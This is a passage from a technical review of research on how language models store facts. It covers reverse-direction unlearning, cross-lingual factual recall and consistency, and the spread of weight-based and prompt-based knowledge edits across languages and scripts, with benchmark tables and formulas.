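Peleg and colleagues repeated the experiment with reverse questions in the training data. The share of facts revealed by reverse questions fell from 92% to 0% for NPO and from 92% to 24% for PDU, but only from 100% to 96% for RMU. The new training data also added more varied facts for the model to keep, so the improvement may not come from the reverse questions alone. The learning rate also mattered. Even with reverse questions in the training data, JensUn left 96% of the facts recoverable in reverse at one learning rate and none at twice that rate.

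*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, includes reverse questions among nine kinds of attack meant to recover deleted knowledge about 200 famous people. It wasn't designed to test deletion in one direction. Researchers receive only the name of the person to forget, and the proposed approach trains the model on texts it writes about that person, which can state a fact in either order. Peleg and colleagues also object that RWKU's reverse questions aren't tied to specific facts.

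### The missing deletion experiment

A clean test would use invented pairs of names and descriptions, like the celebrities in the reversal-curse experiments, so that neither the name nor the description gives a clue to the other. The model would learn each pair in both orders until it could answer in both directions. Researchers would then delete half of the pairs using only forward questions and ask about those pairs in reverse. A second run would delete pairs using only reverse questions and ask about them with forward ones.

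A test of this would have to mix the forward and reverse sentences during training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then used the same procedure to delete one of the datasets. The models usually forgot that dataset most slowly when they had learned it last. If a model learned all the reverse sentences after the forward ones, the reverse answers might outlast a deletion just because they were learned later.

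The pairs to keep should include similar names and descriptions, in both directions, so that the model can't succeed by refusing every question of that kind. The researchers should also compare the probability of the deleted name with that of a random name, because a model can refuse to state a name to which it still assigns a high probability. A copy of the model trained without the deleted pairs would show how the model behaves when it has never learned them.

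If the reverse answers kept their full probability under several deletion methods, the model would most likely be storing the two directions separately, although a single record that is read out in two ways could give the same result. The family models in which edits did spread could again serve as a control. If deleting the forward fact removed the reverse answer in those models but not in ordinary ones, the deletion method probably wouldn't explain the difference.

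## Do different languages draw on the same stored fact?

To some extent, they do. When a multilingual model answers a factual question, its middle layers work in much the same way in every language, while the layers that process the question and produce the answer vary more by language. A model can therefore find the right answer to a Chinese question and still write the wrong one, or miss a fact in Chinese that it states correctly in English. It is less clear whether the shared processing happens in English, as several research groups have proposed, or whether it uses a single stored copy of the fact.

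### Answers differ between languages

Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) turned 58,807 facts into four-option questions in 12 languages for *PolyFact*. Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on text in many languages, answered 54.2% correctly in the nine languages with the most data and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. It got 5.3% of the facts right in all 12 languages, and OLMo-2-7B, trained mostly on English text, got 1.7%. This last measure is strict, because a model that was right 95% of the time in each language, with independent errors, would get only 54% of the facts right in all 12.

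Larger models differ less between languages, but the differences don't disappear. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models on the same questions in six languages, and several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found unstable answers to open questions in four models, including Llama 4 Maverick. Some variation is legitimate, however. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that questions tied to a culture or region may need different answers in different languages.

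A wrong answer in Hindi may only mean that the training text never stated the fact in Hindi. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used such gaps to build *ECLeKTic*. They wrote questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German films, and translated them into the other 11. A model that answers correctly in another language has probably carried the fact across, although the team could only assume that the training text had the same gaps as Wikipedia.

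Gemini 2.0 Pro answered just over 41% of the questions correctly in both the original language and another one. Of the facts it knew in the original language, it could state 65% in another. Facts transferred much more easily between languages with the same script. The transfer rate was 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian, though German supplied only 16 questions.

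Hints raised the transfer score of a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 62.3% to 70.0% when the prompt named the original language and to 75.8% when it gave the article's title. Naming the language may make guessing easier, but it doesn't supply the answer, so the model had probably stored some of these facts and couldn't retrieve them in the second language without a hint.

### Learning facts in several languages

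In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how such differences arise during the training of OLMo-7B. They tested the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at regular intervals and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of each fact. English accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 training steps and barely improved afterwards. By the end of the period they studied, the logarithm of this document count correlated at 0.93 with the chance of a correct answer across all 12 languages combined.

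The model also got some facts right that were rare in the language of the question, 238 in Korean and seven in English. Liu and colleagues attribute most of them to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. For these questions, the model's internal states were closer to those for the English versions than they were for rare facts it got wrong. But the correct answers were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion, where guessing is easiest, so transfer may account for fewer of them than the count suggests.

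OLMo's training text was fixed, so the study could not establish what makes transfer succeed. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. The two "languages" were sets of sentence templates with no words in common, but the names, cities and years were the same in both. Each fact appeared in one or both languages. Every model learned to answer almost perfectly in the language it had read a fact in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

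The models that transferred facts well had developed similar internal states for the same fact in both languages early in training. The team measured this with a score that divides the similarity between a fact's two language versions by the similarity among its versions in one language:

unification = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X and Y are the sets of internal states for one fact in the two languages. Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

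Two properties of the data made models worse at transferring facts between languages. One was how well the language predicted the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. Transfer improved when the researchers added facts that evened out how often each city or year appeared in the two languages, even though no additional facts appeared in both. The other was how easily the model could tell the languages apart. Models that read text letter by letter transferred facts better when both languages were in lowercase than when one was in capitals.

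This could explain why a shared script helps real models, since a model can recognize Greek text immediately from its letters. The experiment spelled every name the same way in both languages, but in real text a model must also learn that "Canada" and "加拿大" name the same country.

### Copying a half-finished question into another language

These results show when facts transfer, but not at which point in answering a question the processing of different languages converges. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) examined this in three models in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* XGLM and EuroLLM predict the next token, while mT5 has one part that processes the whole input and another that generates the output. The team started from a three-step account of how English models recall facts. First, the layers add known attributes to the representation of the subject's name.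 Information about the relation and the subject then moves to the last token of the question. Finally, the later layers extract the answer.

Much of this account also held for multilingual models. In EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM, causal tracing again pointed to feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name, the location that editing methods target. The patterns were similar across languages. Extraction differed from that in English models, where attention does most of the extracting. In XGLM and EuroLLM, late feed-forward layers also extracted answers, and for most languages they did so without attention extracting them first.

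To find out where language enters, the researchers copied the state of the last token from an English question into another question at the same layer, then let the model continue. They varied which features the two questions had in common:

| English question that supplies the state | Question that receives it | Revealing answer | What the copied state contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | Berlin | the relation, but not the answer |
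| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | Berlin, not the Spanish "Berlín" | the output language, but not the answer |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | París | the relation, but not the output language |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, the middle layers produced answers like "París" in the last row, so the last token had received the relation but not yet the output language. It received the language somewhat later, just before extraction. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time, and the researchers could not separate them.

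The second row matters most for storage because an English instruction to name a capital worked on a subject that the model had read in Spanish. The representation of "Alemania" must therefore have contained the capital in a form that the English instruction could use. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of subject and relation are largely language-independent, while extraction is language-specific.

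But the format could be shared even if the stored fact isn't. Separate weights could respond to "Germany" and "Alemania" and write the same kind of content into the model's internal state. Editing the fact in one language is a more direct test of whether the weights are shared. The sample was also biased toward finding shared storage, because the researchers used only questions that the models answered correctly. XGLM answered 1,812 English questions correctly but only six in Japanese, so they left Japanese out.

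### Finding the answer, then translating it

Wrong answers can show which step breaks down. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied right and wrong answers in Llama-3.2-3B, using 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They mainly used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the state in an earlier layer. This gives a ranking of words as if the model had to answer at that point.

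When the model answered a Japanese question correctly, the English answer began to rise in the ranking at around layer 10 and ranked first on average at layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. The team therefore proposes that the model uses its English recall process for questions in every language, then converts the answer into the language of the question.

The model answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly, and the team divided the errors into two kinds:

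- In 21.7% of the errors, the English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model failed to convert it.
- In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never reached the top, so recall itself had failed.

Lack of vocabulary can't explain all the conversion failures. When the researchers gave the model the English answer and asked for a translation, it succeeded 56.1% of the time. To encourage the same process during recall, they computed a difference between two averages:

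Δ = (average state on translation prompts) − (average state on factual questions)

Adding Δ to the last token's state at layer 21 raised the rate of successful conversion from 39.56% to 67.74%.

When studying recall failures, the team found that the word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at layer 16 for 43.3% of English questions but 32.65% of non-English ones. They built a second vector by averaging the model's states on questions that followed five worked examples, and added it to layer 3 at double strength. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 points across the five non-English languages, and by 37.6 points in the weakest one.

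Each vector is an average over many relations and languages, so it can't contain the answer to a particular question. The gains must come mainly from facts the model had already stored but was failing to use. Some of the improvement may also come from clearer instructions about the kind of answer expected, since putting five worked examples in the prompt worked even better. The experiment covered one fairly small model and ten relations, so the proportions of the two errors may differ for other models or relations.

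### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, attribute more of the problem to conversion. They studied LLaMA2-7B, whose training text was 89.7% English, and BLOOM-560M, whose training text was 31.3% English. They compared the models' internal states for English questions with those for questions in other languages, varying whether the two questions had the same relation and the same answer.

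In LLaMA2, hidden states for different relations began to separate at about layer 9. From layer 12, states also separated when the relation was the same but the answers differed, as with the capitals of Canada and Spain. States for the same fact in two languages stayed close until layer 28, their similarity peaking at about 0.8. The model therefore appears to process the relation first, then the object, and then the language of the answer. BLOOM went through the same stages, with the object stage between layers 15 and 19.

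When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 favored "Ottawa" in English in its middle layers but answered "多伦多" (Toronto). Average rankings across its wrong answers showed the same pattern, with the right answer rising in the middle layers and a wrong one in the target language overtaking it near the end.

To test whether the last layers were responsible, the researchers skipped them. For each language they fitted a linear function that maps the state at a late layer directly to the final state:

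final state ≈ W · (state at layer n) + b

They fitted W and b on questions that the model had answered correctly. The shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. It did better than fine-tuning on a small set of facts, and much better than translating the questions into English and the answers back with Google Translate.

The improvement supports the claim that the last layers cause errors, but the shortcut removed only about 15% of the errors in each model. The rest may come from earlier stages, or need a more flexible correction than a linear function. Wang and colleagues focused on questions that the models answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. This excludes facts that the models lacked in every language, which raises the share of conversion failures. Lu and colleagues counted every wrong answer, which probably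 explains part of their higher share of recall failures. They also used a different model and different questions.

### Failing in one language only

If a model stores a fact once but needs a separate read-out for each language, that read-out can fail either on the way into the shared stage or on the way out. As a rough approximation,

P(right answer in Korean) ≈ P(the Korean question reaches the fact) × P(the answer comes out in Korean, once reached)

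Suppose a model finds the stored fact for half of the Korean questions it is asked, and converts the answer into Korean in 40% of those cases. It will then answer 20% of Korean questions correctly, even if it answers 80% of the English ones from the same stored facts. Improving either step would raise the Korean score without adding any facts.

Names are one obstacle to recalling the same fact in different languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models in 17 languages on facts and on translating the names in them. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the object in either direction between two languages, it answered correctly in both less than 10% of the time. Being able to translate a name was not enough, though. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 could translate at least one of the two names in at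 least one direction for nearly every fact, but it answered only 64% correctly in both languages.

The researchers then added the English name to the question, so a Japanese question about France had "France" in brackets after "フランス". This raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from 43% to 56%. Gemma, which was trained on more languages, improved only from 73% to 76%. The English name helps the model identify the subject without giving any information about the answer, and the benefit is largest where the training text contained few foreign names.

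Switching languages during reasoning can similarly improve recall, according to *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), which also reports that some facts are accessible in one language but stay latent in another. Consistency improved more than the gains in accuracy alone could explain.

This approximation omits facts that a model has memorized separately in one language. A model that has read the same Korean sentence many times might complete it without using the shared stage. The strong effect of frequency in OLMo does not settle whether models store such separate copies, because reading a fact more often in Catalan could create a Catalan copy, or it could merely give the model practice in recognizing the Catalan names and writing the Catalan answer.

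### Does the shared stage work in English?

The evidence for a shared stage is stronger than the evidence that this stage is in English. Much of the evidence for English comes from models trained mainly on English. On Chinese questions, LLaMA2's middle layers decoded mostly into English words, but BLOOM's decoded into a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites similar findings for two Japanese models, Swallow (a version of Llama-2 with further training in Japanese) and LLM-jp, which both default to their main training language instead of English. The pivot language, if there is one, therefore depends on the training text.

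The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English. It has to express a state as words, so a state that represents "capital city of Canada" in no particular language will appear as whichever word lies closest, and in an English-heavy model that word is likely to be English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with other methods on the same internal states, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One alternative groups the states that a layer produces for text in each language into a cluster, then calculates which cluster a new state most resembles, without converting any state into words.

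The two methods often disagreed about the dominant language. In Llama-3.1, from the same family as the model in *Paths Not Taken*, the logit lens still showed a lot of English between the middle and the last quarter of the layers, while the clusters already favored the language of the question. A third method, the tuned lens, also favored the language of the question. It trains a correction for each layer to match the final state, so it may attribute the eventual output to earlier layers. Bayazit and colleagues stress that nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly, so their comparison can't establish which method is right.

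The copying experiments suggest that EuroLLM and XGLM extract the answer directly in the required language rather than finding it in English and translating it. If EuroLLM translated "Paris" from English, copying the state of the English question into a Spanish one should at some layer have produced "París", the English question's answer in Spanish. This seldom happened, and information about the output language usually reached the last token before the answer did. Llama may work differently because its training text contains more English, but nobody has shown this by running the same experiment on both Llama and these models.

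The successful interventions also don't prove that the middle stage is English. The vectors in *Paths Not Taken* were averages over several languages, and they would also work if the middle layers held language-neutral concepts that English questions reach more reliably. Some behavioral evidence also points away from English. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini answered questions better in their original language than in English translation. Accuracy also fell when models both read the question and reasoned in English. These results concern the language of prompts and reasoning, not the hidden layers, but they would be odd if English were always the best route to a fact.

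Other work questions how language-neutral the middle layers are. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) argues that features specific to one language occur throughout the layers, not mainly in the first and last ones as is commonly thought. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 matched models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. Adding a language changed how the models represented English concepts more than changing the random seed did, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. The models were small and the study concerned concepts, not facts. Even so, the changes to the English representations are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model keeps a fixed English store and merely translates other languages into it.

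## How far does an edit made in one language reach into others?

When researchers edit a fact in English by changing a model's weights, the new answer appears in French or Spanish roughly half the time and almost never in Chinese. This is good evidence that models store some facts jointly for languages that share an alphabet. It is weaker evidence of separate storage for languages that don't, because an edit can fail to change the shared copy of a fact. Researchers have made edits spread much further, but only by training a system to spread them or by putting the new fact in the prompt. Neither method shows how the model stored the original fact.

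### Editing as a measuring instrument

Ifergan and colleagues define two quantities for a pair of languages, A and B:

consistency(A → B) = P(the model knows the fact in B | it knows the fact in A)

sharing(A → B) = P(the edit shows in B | the edit worked in A)

A model "knows" a fact in a language if it answers correctly in that language. Suppose a model knows 200 facts in Italian and 120 of them in Hindi as well. Its consistency from Italian to Hindi is 60%. Researchers then try to replace the Italian answers with false ones and succeed for 160 facts. If 24 of those false answers also appear in Hindi, sharing from Italian to Hindi is 15%. Either percentage can be different when measured from Hindi to Italian.

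Their dataset, CLIKE (Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing), holds about 35,000 facts from Wikidata across 14 relations and 13 languages, with three wordings of each relation per language. The team tested four models with 7 billion parameters each: BLOOM, which is multilingual, Qwen, which is built for Chinese and English, and Llama-2 and Mistral, which are mainly English. In each language, they picked 500 facts that the model already gave correctly and assigned each a false answer from the same relation, such as a different birthplace. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT and a form of fine-tuning that trains the middle layers on one sentence.

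The models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in an average one. If they could get all 42.5% right in every language, their best score would rise by about 54%. The published paper gives this gain as 53% in its results and 150% in its abstract. The larger figure probably comes from misreading the ratio of the two scores, 1.54, as an increase of about 150%.

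### Sharing follows the script

The table gives Ifergan and colleagues' ROME results for Mistral. Each number is the percentage of answers, across all wordings, that matched the false answer.

| Language of the edit | English | French | Russian | Ukrainian | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66 | 42 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| French | 70 | 69 | 16 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Russian | 26 | 20 | 52 | 45 | 3 | 1 |
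| Hindi | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 35 | 0 |
| Chinese | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 35 |

French edits reached English as often as they reached other French wordings, and Russian edits reached Ukrainian almost as often as Russian. Edits transferred much less often between scripts, and the rate depended on the direction. Russian edits appeared in 26% of English answers, while English edits appeared in 10% of Russian ones. The team suggests that transfer towards English and other Latin-script languages is easier because their text dominates the training data and produces more robust representations. This imbalance would not occur if the model stored each fact once and could retrieve it equally well from both languages.

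Models often gave the same answers in two languages (high consistency) even when few edits made in one carried over to the other (low sharing). For pairs of languages with different scripts, BLOOM had the highest averages of the four models, at 36% consistency and 8.4% sharing. Most of the models also agreed fairly often across Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, but edits in these languages rarely spread to one another. Answers in Cyrillic-script languages agreed more with those in Latin-script languages than with one another, but edits spread more among the Cyrillic-script languages.

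The gap between 36% and 8.4% overstates how separately BLOOM stores the facts. The team edited facts that the model knew in the first language, whether or not it knew them in the second, and an edit can hardly show up in a language where the model could not retrieve the original fact. But even if every successful transfer fell among the 36% of facts that BLOOM knew in both languages, only about a quarter of those facts would have transferred (8.4 ÷ 36 = 23%).

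Weak editing also lowers the scores. Fine-tuning made Mistral complete the edited English sentence correctly 98% of the time, but the model gave the new answer only 30% of the time across English wordings and about 15% of the time in French, Italian and Spanish. ROME's scores were more than twice as high across English wordings and in each of the other three languages. The strong correlation between the methods' results therefore means that they agree on which languages share more, but not on how much.

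How far an edit spread also varied with the kind of fact. Edits to countries, continents, musical instruments, and years of birth and death spread easily, while edits to authors, film directors and cities spread less. A year is written the same way in most of the 13 languages, so the model doesn't need to translate it. There are also only a few continents, so a model whose old answer has been disturbed may give the new one by chance.

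### Spelling or meaning?

French and English texts usually spell a person's name identically, so the model receives the same tokens for "Alan Turing" in both. ROME attaches its edit to a key computed from the subject's name, and the same name should produce a similar key. The two languages would then share the stored fact, but only because they spell the name the same way. One could test this by editing a fact in English and then asking about it in Russian with the name in Latin letters. If the model gave the new answer, the obstacle to transfer would be recognizing the name in Cyrillic.

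Even after more training in a second language, edits rarely carried over between that language and English. Ifergan and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2 with extra pretraining in Chinese. Only 2% of its Chinese edits carried over to English, and 4% of its English edits carried over to Chinese. In a version of Mistral with extra Hebrew, 10% of Hebrew edits carried over to English and 6% of English edits carried over to Hebrew. Both models had gained knowledge in the new language and lost some in English.

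Script does not fully explain how far an edit spreads. In BLOOM, 28% of Italian edits reached Hindi, which uses a different script. The team also reports relatively high sharing between Hindi and Bengali in the models that handle both well, and treats the two as having one script, although Bengali has its own. The ROME scores for Mistral don't support the claim of high sharing, since Hindi edits appeared in only 4% of Bengali answers.

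### Studies built to test transfer

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested whether existing editing methods work across languages. They used GPT models to translate a standard English editing dataset, ZsRE, into Chinese, and human translators corrected about 6% of the 1,037 test items. The resulting benchmark, Bi-ZsRE, tests edited models on reworded questions, unrelated questions and questions that require reasoning from the new fact. They ran seven editing methods on four bilingual models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives exact-match scores for edits made in English to one of these models, Chinese-LLaMA-2.

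| Method | Reworded question in English | Reworded question in Chinese | Unrelated Chinese answers unchanged | Reasoning question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.06 | 3.28 | 84.96 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 61.43 | 3.95 | 93.54 | 0.00 |
| SERAC | 82.64 | 2.60 | 93.44 | 0.00 |
| IKE | 99.32 | 77.72 | 4.63 | 4.82 |

SERAC stores edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide whether a new question concerns one of them. Its English edits failed in Chinese as badly as those of the methods that change the weights. IKE, which works only through the prompt, transferred far better, but it changed almost every unrelated Chinese answer. Edits made in Chinese transferred no better to English, where ROME and MEMIT edits worked on reworded questions less than 3% of the time. Weight edits transferred best in Baichuan2, the strongest of the four models in both languages, where MEMIT carried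 11.09% of English edits into Chinese.

*Breaking Boundaries* (Banerjee, Halder et al., 2024) tested ROME and MEMIT on about 550 edits from each of two datasets, translated from English into seven other languages. On the CounterFact dataset, English edits made with ROME took effect in German, Spanish, Italian and French 45% to 57% of the time, compared with 81% to 87% for edits made directly in those languages. On ZsRE, the rates were lower, at 22% to 39%.

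The language of the edit mattered less for reworded questions. After ROME edits, Mistral gave the new answer to 29% of reworded French questions when the edit was in French and 28% when it was in English. Part of the apparent loss between close languages therefore comes from ROME edits often failing on new wordings.

Transfer to Tamil and Kannada was 0% to 1% in models specialized in those languages. The Hindi results conflict. On CounterFact, 56% of English edits made with ROME reportedly carried over to Hindi, although only 2% of ROME edits made directly in Hindi succeeded. For MEMIT, the same two figures were 2% and 45%. On ZsRE, only 3% of English edits carried over to Hindi with either method. Swapping ROME's two CounterFact figures would make all of these results consistent, so a reporting error is possible.

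Both benchmarks rely on translation from English, which tends to favor facts that matter to English speakers. *CLM-Bench* (2026) introduces a culturally aware benchmark to avoid this. It reports that Chinese and English edits to models such as Llama-3 and Qwen2 are nearly independent and that their effects add up, so editing in both languages works where editing in one does not. The paper attributes this to the geometry of the edits.

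Wei and colleagues built MLaKE from Wikipedia, with knowledge localized to different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing*, Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out a drawback: MLaKE doesn't have the same examples in every language. A low score in one language could therefore reflect harder questions.

### What predicts transfer

Published scores can differ widely for what looks like the same test. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also uses Bi-ZsRE, but reports a score of 49.94 for ROME's English edits when tested in Chinese, against the 3.28 above. The two results come from different models and use different measures. Wu and colleagues use F1, which gives credit for words or characters that an answer shares with the correct one. On Chinese-LLaMA-2, ROME's exact-match score of 3.28 in Chinese corresponded to an F1 score of 23.27,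 and a method that made almost no successful edits still had an F1 score of 12.30.

Wu and colleagues also report scores for a weak form of fine-tuning that reached only 52.92 on the edited English questions. Its scores in other languages show roughly what a model scores by accident, so subtracting them from ROME's scores gives a better estimate of transfer. All the edits below were made in English to Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model.

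| Language of the question | ROME (F1) | Weak fine-tuning (F1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 60.82 | 39.79 | 21.0 |
| French | 56.43 | 39.72 | 16.7 |
| Czech | 56.54 | 41.81 | 14.7 |
| Vietnamese | 56.94 | 46.21 | 10.7 |
| Turkish | 45.76 | 36.86 | 8.9 |
| Russian | 41.69 | 39.79 | 1.9 |
| Thai | 35.44 | 36.44 | −1.0 |
| Chinese | 49.94 | 51.81 | −1.9 |

All the languages written in Latin script gained, and the others gained almost nothing. Among the Latin-script languages, the European ones gained more than Vietnamese and Turkish, which are unrelated to English. So relatedness to English, or the larger amount of European text in the training data, probably adds to the effect of script. The estimate is rough because the weak fine-tuning may itself have transferred some edits.

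The amount of training data in a language is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether edits will reach that language. Llama-2 was trained on far more Russian and Chinese text than text in a typical small language, yet its edits did not reach either, and the extra Chinese pretraining in Ifergan and colleagues' experiment hardly helped. BLOOM's higher sharing across scripts suggests that training on many languages from the start may help more, but BLOOM differs from the other models in other ways.

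### Teaching an editor to cross languages

If an edit doesn't spread to other languages by itself, researchers can train a system to spread it. *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2022) does this with learned editors, small networks that convert a requested change into a change of weights. One of them, MEND, learns to transform the update that ordinary fine-tuning would make into a better one.

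At each training step, the editor makes an edit in one language, and the loss then checks the edited model in others:

loss = λ₁ · L(the new answer, same question in language B) + λ₂ · KL(edited model ‖ original model, unrelated question in language C)

The first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer in language B. The second measures how far the edited model's predictions on an unrelated question have moved from the original model's. The λs weight the terms, and the languages change at random from step to step. This loss trains only the editor.

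The team edited facts in English and tested the edits in 53 languages. They compared editors trained only on English text with editors trained on parallel text, which states the same facts in many languages.

| Editor | New answer appears, English training | New answer appears, parallel training | Unrelated answers unchanged, English training | Unrelated answers unchanged, parallel training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
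| Editable Training | 51.13% | 99.78% | 17.33% | 24.45% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 37.18% | 64.69% | 50.19% | 53.00% |
| MEND | 24.76% | 99.58% | 61.09% | 75.76% |

MEND's 99.58% is impressive, but almost a quarter of unrelated answers still changed. The test also kept the answer in the language of the edit, because many names had no translation in the dataset. After an English edit, a model passed the Chinese test by giving the English name, so the experiment doesn't show that it could state the new fact in Chinese.

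When edits could come from any of the languages, MEND's success fell to 94.83%. The team then gave each language its own mask, which strengthens a small part of the editor's input. They hypothesized that a multilingual model relies partly on different weights for different languages. The masks raised success to 96.12% and the share of unchanged answers from 67.59% to 69.20%.

The method needs parallel text, which is much harder to find for facts than for general language tasks. Its success is also weak evidence of how the model stores facts, because a trained editor could get the same test result whether it changed one shared record or learned to make a separate change for each language.

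### Keeping the edit in the prompt

Wu and colleagues leave the old fact in the weights and train the model to follow a new fact in its prompt, whatever language the question is in. In the first of two stages, their method, X-KDE, fine-tunes the model on examples that state an edit in one language and ask a question in another. Some questions depend on the edit and others don't, so the model also learns when to ignore it.

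The second stage deals with a model that has the right fact but writes it in the wrong language or copies the sound of a name. The training penalizes such answers by comparing their odds with those of the correct Chinese answer:

penalty = −log σ(log(odds of the correct answer / odds of the flawed answer)), where odds = P / (1 − P)

The function σ turns the logarithm of a ratio r into r / (1 + r). If the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and the flawed one 0.2, their odds are 1 and 0.25. The ratio of these odds is 4, so the penalty is −log(4/5), or about 0.22. If the two answers are equally likely, the penalty is about 0.69.

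With edits in English and questions in Chinese, X-KDE scored 94.81 in F1 and IKE scored 67.83. The same kind of training without the cross-lingual examples scored 76.86, so those examples account for most of the gain beyond that score. Averaged over English and 11 other languages, X-KDE scored 90.24 and IKE 76.78, with the largest gap in Thai (89.66 against 54.38). X-KDE also disturbed unrelated answers much less than IKE did. X-KDE's first stage accounts for most of the improvement, and the second adds about three points to the overall average for English edits.

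The training also lowered the model's scores on two English tests of common sense by almost five points each and raised most of its Chinese scores, one of them from 4.67 to 45.13. The team tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters.

A system with thousands of edits can't put all of them in every prompt, so it has to find the relevant ones. Retrieval-based editing keeps the edits in an external memory, searches it for each question and adds the closest match to the prompt. If the search fails, the model answers with the old fact in its weights.

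### Questions that need more than one fact

Changing one fact should also change the answers that depend on it. If Messi joins a new club, the answer to "In which country does Messi's club play?" may change. Researchers call such questions multi-hop, because the answer to one step becomes the subject of the next. Khandelwal and colleagues built a multi-hop benchmark, CroLin-MQuAKE, with questions in English and edits in English, German, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili.

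After its weights were edited with ROME or MEMIT, Llama-2 answered at most 4.2% of the questions correctly, averaged over the eight languages. These scores don't isolate the effect of language, because an error at any step makes the final answer wrong and weight edits do poorly on multi-hop questions even in English. Retrieval systems did better. One of them, MeLLo-CL, reached 10.6% with Llama-2 and a memory of 3,000 invented edits. It has the language model split the question into steps, looks up the closest edit for each step, and asks the model whether that edit contradicts its own answer.

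In a detailed look at 30 examples, MeLLo-CL answered 63.3% correctly when the edits were in English and 33.3% when they were in Hindi. In 60% of the Hindi examples, the search missed the relevant edit and the model then made an error when comparing the search result with its own answer. When the memory held edits in both languages, the search rarely returned the Hindi ones. A rival system matched questions and edits by overlapping words. When asked where Bob Dylan was born, it found the right edit in English, but in German it retrieved a sentence about Dylan speaking Malayalam.

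Khandelwal and colleagues therefore built CLEVER-CKE, a system with a better search. They trained the search component to place the same edit in two languages close together, and to keep apart two edits that differ only in a name. The system uses an edit only if it is similar enough to the question. With Llama-2, accuracy rose to 13.2% on the invented edits. On a second set, based on real changes in the world, it rose from MeLLo-CL's 26.5% to 40.6%. With ChatGPT, the gain on real changes was smaller, from 39.0% to 42.6%.

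Script mattered here too. MeLLo-CL's accuracy was about 20% for edits in Latin-script languages and 11% for the others. Swahili, which has little text online but uses Latin letters, did better than Chinese, Russian and Hindi. The new training for the search component widened the gap between scripts. On a validation set, it raised accuracy from 28% to 62% for German edits and from 20% to 58% for Swahili ones. Accuracy for Russian edits rose only from 16% to 26%, and for Hindi it fell from 16% to 12%. These systems never change the language model's weights, so the effect must come from how well they read and match text in each script. Some of the script pattern in weight edits may have the same cause.

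## Why does a weight edit computed in one language miss the others?

A method such as ROME ties its change to a single key, the one that the edited sentence produces. A Hindi question about the same fact produces a very different key, so almost none of the change takes effect. Even if all of it took effect, it would differ from the change that an edit computed in Hindi would make. Verma and colleagues measured both problems by editing Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in English and testing the edits in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Their formulas describe exactly what happens at the edited layer, but they predict much less well which languages an edit will reach, and they are weak evidence about how many copies of a fact the model stores.

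### What an English edit adds

Suppose a researcher edits the English sentence about Valentina Tereshkova so that she becomes the first woman to climb Everest. ROME changes one matrix, W, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. It adds

ΔW = r₁ · (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁), where r₁ = v₁ − W k₁

The symbols have these roles:

- k₁ is the key that the layer forms at the end of Tereshkova's name in English. In Llama-3.1-8B it is a list of 14,336 numbers.
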